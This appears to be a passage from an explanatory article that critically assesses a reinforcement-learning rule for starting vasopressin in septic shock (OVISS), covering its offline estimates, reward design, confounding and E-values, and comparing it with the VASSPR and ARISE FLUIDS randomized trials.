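| California, for testing | 5 | 628 | 24% | – | 41% |
| MIMIC-IV | 1 | 3,056 | 48% | 87% | 38% |
| eICU | 208 | 910 | 20% | 89% | 28% |
| Pittsburgh | 18 | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 43% |

In the three outside databases, doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, and the rule would have given it to 87%. The rule would typically have started the drug in less sick patients, with a SOFA score of 7 instead of 9 and a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg per kg per minute instead of 0.37. The median time from the onset of shock to the start of vasopressin was 4 hours under the rule and 5 hours in practice. In the Boston data, though, the rule's median was an hour later than the doctors'.

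These medians describe different groups of patients. The rule would have started vasopressin in 8,884 patients, and doctors started it in 3,186. The rule differed most from practice in who would get the drug at all. The two groups had 2,362 patients in common, so the rule would have treated about 6,500 patients, nearly two thirds of all patients, whose doctors never gave the drug.

Kalimouttou and colleagues found that the time since shock began, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and the lactate level influenced the rule most. They used Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs according to how much each input changes it.

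The main offline result was a WIS difference of 31 in favour of the rule, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. The difference was also positive for each part of the reward. In the 628 test patients from the California hospitals, the difference was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129, so the result for that group was inconclusive.

For the second result, the researchers recorded whether the doctors had acted as the rule advised in each hour. They then estimated the odds of death with a regression that used inverse probability weights, which are closely related to importance weights, to balance recorded differences between patients. Agreement with the rule was associated with lower mortality, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91). It was also associated with half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, but not with any difference in mechanical ventilation.

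Many clinicians took this as support for earlier treatment. CHEST Physician's *study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* presented the odds ratio as the result of following the model's recommendations. Kalimouttou and colleagues more carefully called the finding an association, wrote that confounding might have hidden the true effects, and said that randomized trials were needed before bedside use.

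### How much evidence the OVISS estimates contain

Of the 2,362 patients whom the doctors treated and the rule would also have treated, only 338 (14%) received vasopressin in the same hour that the rule first recommended it. If weighted importance sampling required an exact match, those 338 would have to represent all 8,884 patients whom the rule would treat, about 26 each. The main text doesn't report the effective sample size, so readers can't judge how unequal the weights were.

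The difference of 31 is also hard to interpret. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, puts the penalty for a death at 20 points. About 41% of the patients in the outside databases died, so if the penalty counts once per patient, preventing every death would raise the average by about 8 points. Yet the published difference for the mortality component alone is 29. The scores must be on some other scale, and nobody can convert the difference into lives saved from the reward values alone.

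Murray and colleagues also object to the reward. Each reduction in the norepinephrine dose earned one point, and these points can add up to more than the penalty for death. For example, a patient's norepinephrine dose could fall in 24 evenly spaced hours before the patient dies at 48 hours. With the study's discount of 0.99 per hour, the reductions would add about 19 points and the death would subtract about 12, for a net score of about +7 from these two items alone.

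Vasopressin raises blood pressure and so lets doctors reduce norepinephrine, whether or not it saves lives. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, a review of the drug, concludes that the two large trials VASST and VANISH confirmed this effect without showing lower mortality overall. Rewarding an algorithm for each reduction in norepinephrine therefore favors recommending vasopressin for almost everyone. This problem does not affect the odds ratio in the same way, because its outcome was death, but the rule against which doctors' decisions were compared came from this reward.

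Unrecorded reasons for treatment decisions could have distorted the odds ratio. In most disagreements, the rule would have given vasopressin and the doctors did not. If a family had decided to limit treatment, the doctors would add no further drugs, the patient would probably die, and the death would make disagreeing with the rule look more dangerous. Hidden factors could also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. For example, doctors might have held back because a surgeon had just drained the source of the infection and the patient was about to improve. Kalimouttou and colleagues list the source of infection and the time of its treatment among the information missing from their data.

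They measured how strong such a factor would have to be with an *E-value*. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain an association away. For a risk ratio $R$ above one,

$$E = R + \sqrt{R\,(R-1)}.$$

To calculate an E-value for an association below one, researchers first invert it. When the outcome is common, they usually take the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio. Here $R = \sqrt{1/0.81} = 1.11$, which gives an E-value of 1.46, the published figure. A hidden factor that made agreement with the rule 46% more common and changed the risk of death by the same ratio could account for the whole result. The end of the confidence interval nearest one, 0.91, gives an E-value of 1.27, so a weaker factor could remove the statistical significance. A family's decision to stop treatment raises the risk of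 death by far more than this.

The researchers also ran two tests in which they expected no association. One replaced the outcome with whether a patient died in an odd or even time block. The other replaced the rule with always starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. The odds ratios were 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44) and 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Neither differs significantly from one, which is reassuring, but the intervals include distortions about as large as the effect the tests were meant to check.

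The result was also sensitive to choices that have nothing to do with patients.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death when doctors agreed with the rule |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Hospital and unit features added, Pittsburgh data | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Discount of 0.95 per hour instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not significant |
| Equal weight for every part of the reward | Not significant |

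Each change produces a slightly different rule, so some variation is natural, but a large benefit from better timing should remain when the time step changes from one hour to two.

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their learned rule with three simple ones: start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg per kg per minute, or when blood pressure is still low after 12 hours. All three did worse than ordinary care. Murray and colleagues point out that these rules start the drug later than current guidance suggests. They would have preferred a norepinephrine threshold of 0.25, a lactate threshold of 2, or a start six hours after shock begins. Without a comparison with these earlier starts, the study can't show whether a complicated learned rule is any better than telling doctors to start sooner.

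### The VASSPR trial

A randomized trial of starting vasopressin sooner was already under way when OVISS appeared. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, VASSPR, which ran at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho from February 2024 to July 2025. It compared two thresholds for adding vasopressin at a fixed dose. Nurses started it when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg of norepinephrine per kg per minute under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other.

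The researchers randomized hospitals instead of patients. Each hospital started with a randomly chosen threshold and switched to the other every month. A patient's group depended on the threshold in force at the hospital when vasopressor treatment began, and patients stayed in that group even if the hospital switched during their stay. The trial excluded no adults who met its definition of septic shock.

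The trial evaluated a deployed policy in the sense used above, because doctors could still depart from the assigned threshold. To encourage them to follow it, the hospitals built the threshold into the standard electronic order for vasopressors, made that order the default, and showed an alert when a doctor ordered norepinephrine without it. The analysis compared patients by the strategy assigned to them, whatever treatment they received. Doctors' unrecorded judgements could still influence who got the drug, but the assigned strategy depended on the month a patient fell ill, so the two groups should have been alike.

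The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. The researchers planned for about 2,050 patients, which would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from the 33% expected in the higher-threshold group to 27.6%. This calculation assumed that about 30% of patients would never need a dose of 0.1, so the strategy would make no difference to them.

The trial enrolled 3,959 adults, and *JAMA* published the results in October 2026. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports that survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery were similar in the two groups, with no significant differences over 28 days. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, was slightly more common with early vasopressin. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that earlier treatment improved neither mortality nor the other outcomes.

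Europa Press does not give the mortality in each group, but with 3,959 patients and mortality of about a third, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, before any adjustment for patients being grouped within hospitals. If mortality in the two groups was nearly equal, the 95% interval would run from roughly 3 points lower to 3 points higher with early treatment.

That would rule out the 5.4-point benefit the researchers had planned for, but not a difference of one or two points, which matters for a disease this common. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before adding vasopressin. A non-significant difference supports that conclusion only to the extent that its interval excludes harm, and a 3-point increase in mortality would mean one more death for every 33 patients.

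### What the trial says about the learned rule

VASSPR is relevant to the claim most readers took from OVISS, that doctors should start vasopressin sooner and in more patients, although it did not test the OVISS rule itself. In the OVISS data, doctors typically started the drug at a norepinephrine dose of 0.37, close to the trial's higher threshold, while the rule started it at 0.20, between the two thresholds. The trial's lower-threshold strategy therefore moved care in the direction the rule recommended.

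The two results are easiest to reconcile if confounding inflated the offline one. There were signs of this before the trial reported. In March 2026, Murray and colleagues noted that the mortality benefit was larger than they would expect from earlier research. They cited a pooled analysis of randomized trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs gave a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04). For a group with 40% mortality, that is a reduction of about 2 percentage points from receiving the drug at all, and changing only the time of the first dose should probably do less. The E-value was also low, and the odds ratio was no longer significant after modest changes to the analysis.

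Someone who believes the OVISS result can answer that the trial may have changed treatment too little. Doctors could ignore the threshold, and 37% departed from the protocol in de Nadal's study even though the rule there did not alternate every month. The thresholds also limit the contrast between the two strategies, because a patient whose shock worsens quickly may go from 0.1 to 0.4 within an hour or two and then receive vasopressin at nearly the same time under both.

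A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. If starting early multiplies the odds of death by 0.81, the OVISS figure, in patients who reach a dose of 0.1, their mortality would fall from the 40% that Peltan and colleagues expected to about 35%. These patients are about 70% of the total, so overall mortality would fall by 3.5 points if all of them received different treatment under the two strategies, and by less if some received the same treatment.

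| Patients reaching 0.1 whose treatment differed between the strategies | Expected difference in mortality | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.5 points | 65% |
| 70% | 2.4 points | 38% |
| 50% | 1.7 points | 22% |

The trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in OVISS if doctors often departed from the assigned threshold. The protocol measures the share of patients who received vasopressin and the highest dose of other vasopressors they received before it, which would show how far care differed between the groups. If these measures differed widely, weak separation would explain little of a null result.

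Another defence is that the benefit comes from choosing the right moment for each patient, which no fixed threshold can do. The rule did start vasopressin at widely varying norepinephrine doses. A quarter of its starts came at 0.08 or less, below the trial's lower threshold, and a quarter at 0.45 or more, above the higher one. Starting everyone early would therefore differ from the rule for both groups.

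This defence requires early vasopressin to help some patients and harm others by similar amounts, so that the effects cancel in the trial. Suppose it lowers mortality by $x$ points in half of the patients and raises it by $x$ points in the other half. A rule that gave it early only to the patients it helps would lower overall mortality by $x/2$ points compared with waiting in everyone. To get the 5-point gain in the example above, the timing of one drug would have to change the risk of death by 10 points in each direction. The rule would also have to tell the two groups apart without error, using measurements that doctors already had.

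The best-known evidence that vasopressin works differently in different patients comes from VASST, a trial of 778 patients. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that among patients with less severe shock, who needed under 15 µg of norepinephrine a minute, 26.5% died within 28 days with vasopressin and 35.7% without it ($p = 0.05$). Kalimouttou and colleagues cite this subgroup in support of their rule, but the result favours early treatment in general. For a 75 kg patient, 15 µg a minute is 0.20 µg per kg per minute, so these are the patients who received vasopressin under VASSPR's lower threshold but had to wait under its higher one. The expected reduction in deaths did not appear.

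An individual rule could still be better than either threshold, but only a trial can show whether it is. Researchers could randomize hospitals to show doctors the rule's advice or not, using electronic orders like those in VASSPR, and compare all patients by group. This comparison would need no importance weights, and its result would include the effect of doctors refusing the advice. Refusals would also increase the number of patients needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%, researchers need about 2,900 patients. If doctors followed only half of the advice and the benefit halved to 2.5 points, they would need about 11,900.

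Such trials are rare. Murray and colleagues note that most AI tools in critical care, like OVISS, have not been tested prospectively in use. The Intermountain hospitals that ran VASSPR are using the same system for further trials within ordinary care, which shows that a hospital group can randomize thousands of patients in under two years.

### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

A randomized trial has also tested the AI Clinician's advice, again indirectly. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. ARISE FLUIDS, published in 2026, tested a shift in this direction.

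According to Critical Care Reviews, researchers at 51 sites in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland enrolled adults with early septic shock in the emergency department who had already received 1 to 2 litres of fluid. They randomly assigned patients to restricted fluid with earlier vasopressors or to more fluid with later vasopressors. The main outcome was the number of days a patient was alive and out of hospital in the first 90 days. *ARISE FLUIDS* (Morgenstern, 2026) appraises the same comparison for emergency doctors.

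The early-vasopressor strategy did not reduce deaths. Clinicians commenting on McMaster Optimal Aging point out that mortality at 28 and 90 days was higher with early vasopressors, although the difference was not statistically significant. One thought the main outcome hid this difference and doubted that the two strategies were equivalent. Fluid in the lungs was more common with the larger fluid volumes (5.0% of patients vs. 0.6%), but this did not lead to more mechanical ventilation. Patients given early vasopressors needed kidney replacement therapy about 20% more often, but this difference was also not statistically significant.

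The trial provides little evidence about any single recommendation of the AI Clinician, whose advice varied with the patient's state. A policy can favour vasopressors on average and still give extra fluid to the patients who need it. The AI Clinician's records also came from intensive care, where patients have usually received several litres of fluid before the first recorded decision, while ARISE FLUIDS began in the emergency department.

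But the comparison limits the possible explanations for the AI Clinician's offline score, which implied almost no deaths. If part of the apparent gain came from using less fluid and more vasopressor overall, a trial of that change should have shown some sign of benefit. In ARISE FLUIDS, slightly more patients died with less fluid and more vasopressor. The gain would then have to come entirely from matching doses to individual patients, and the records contain little evidence about that.
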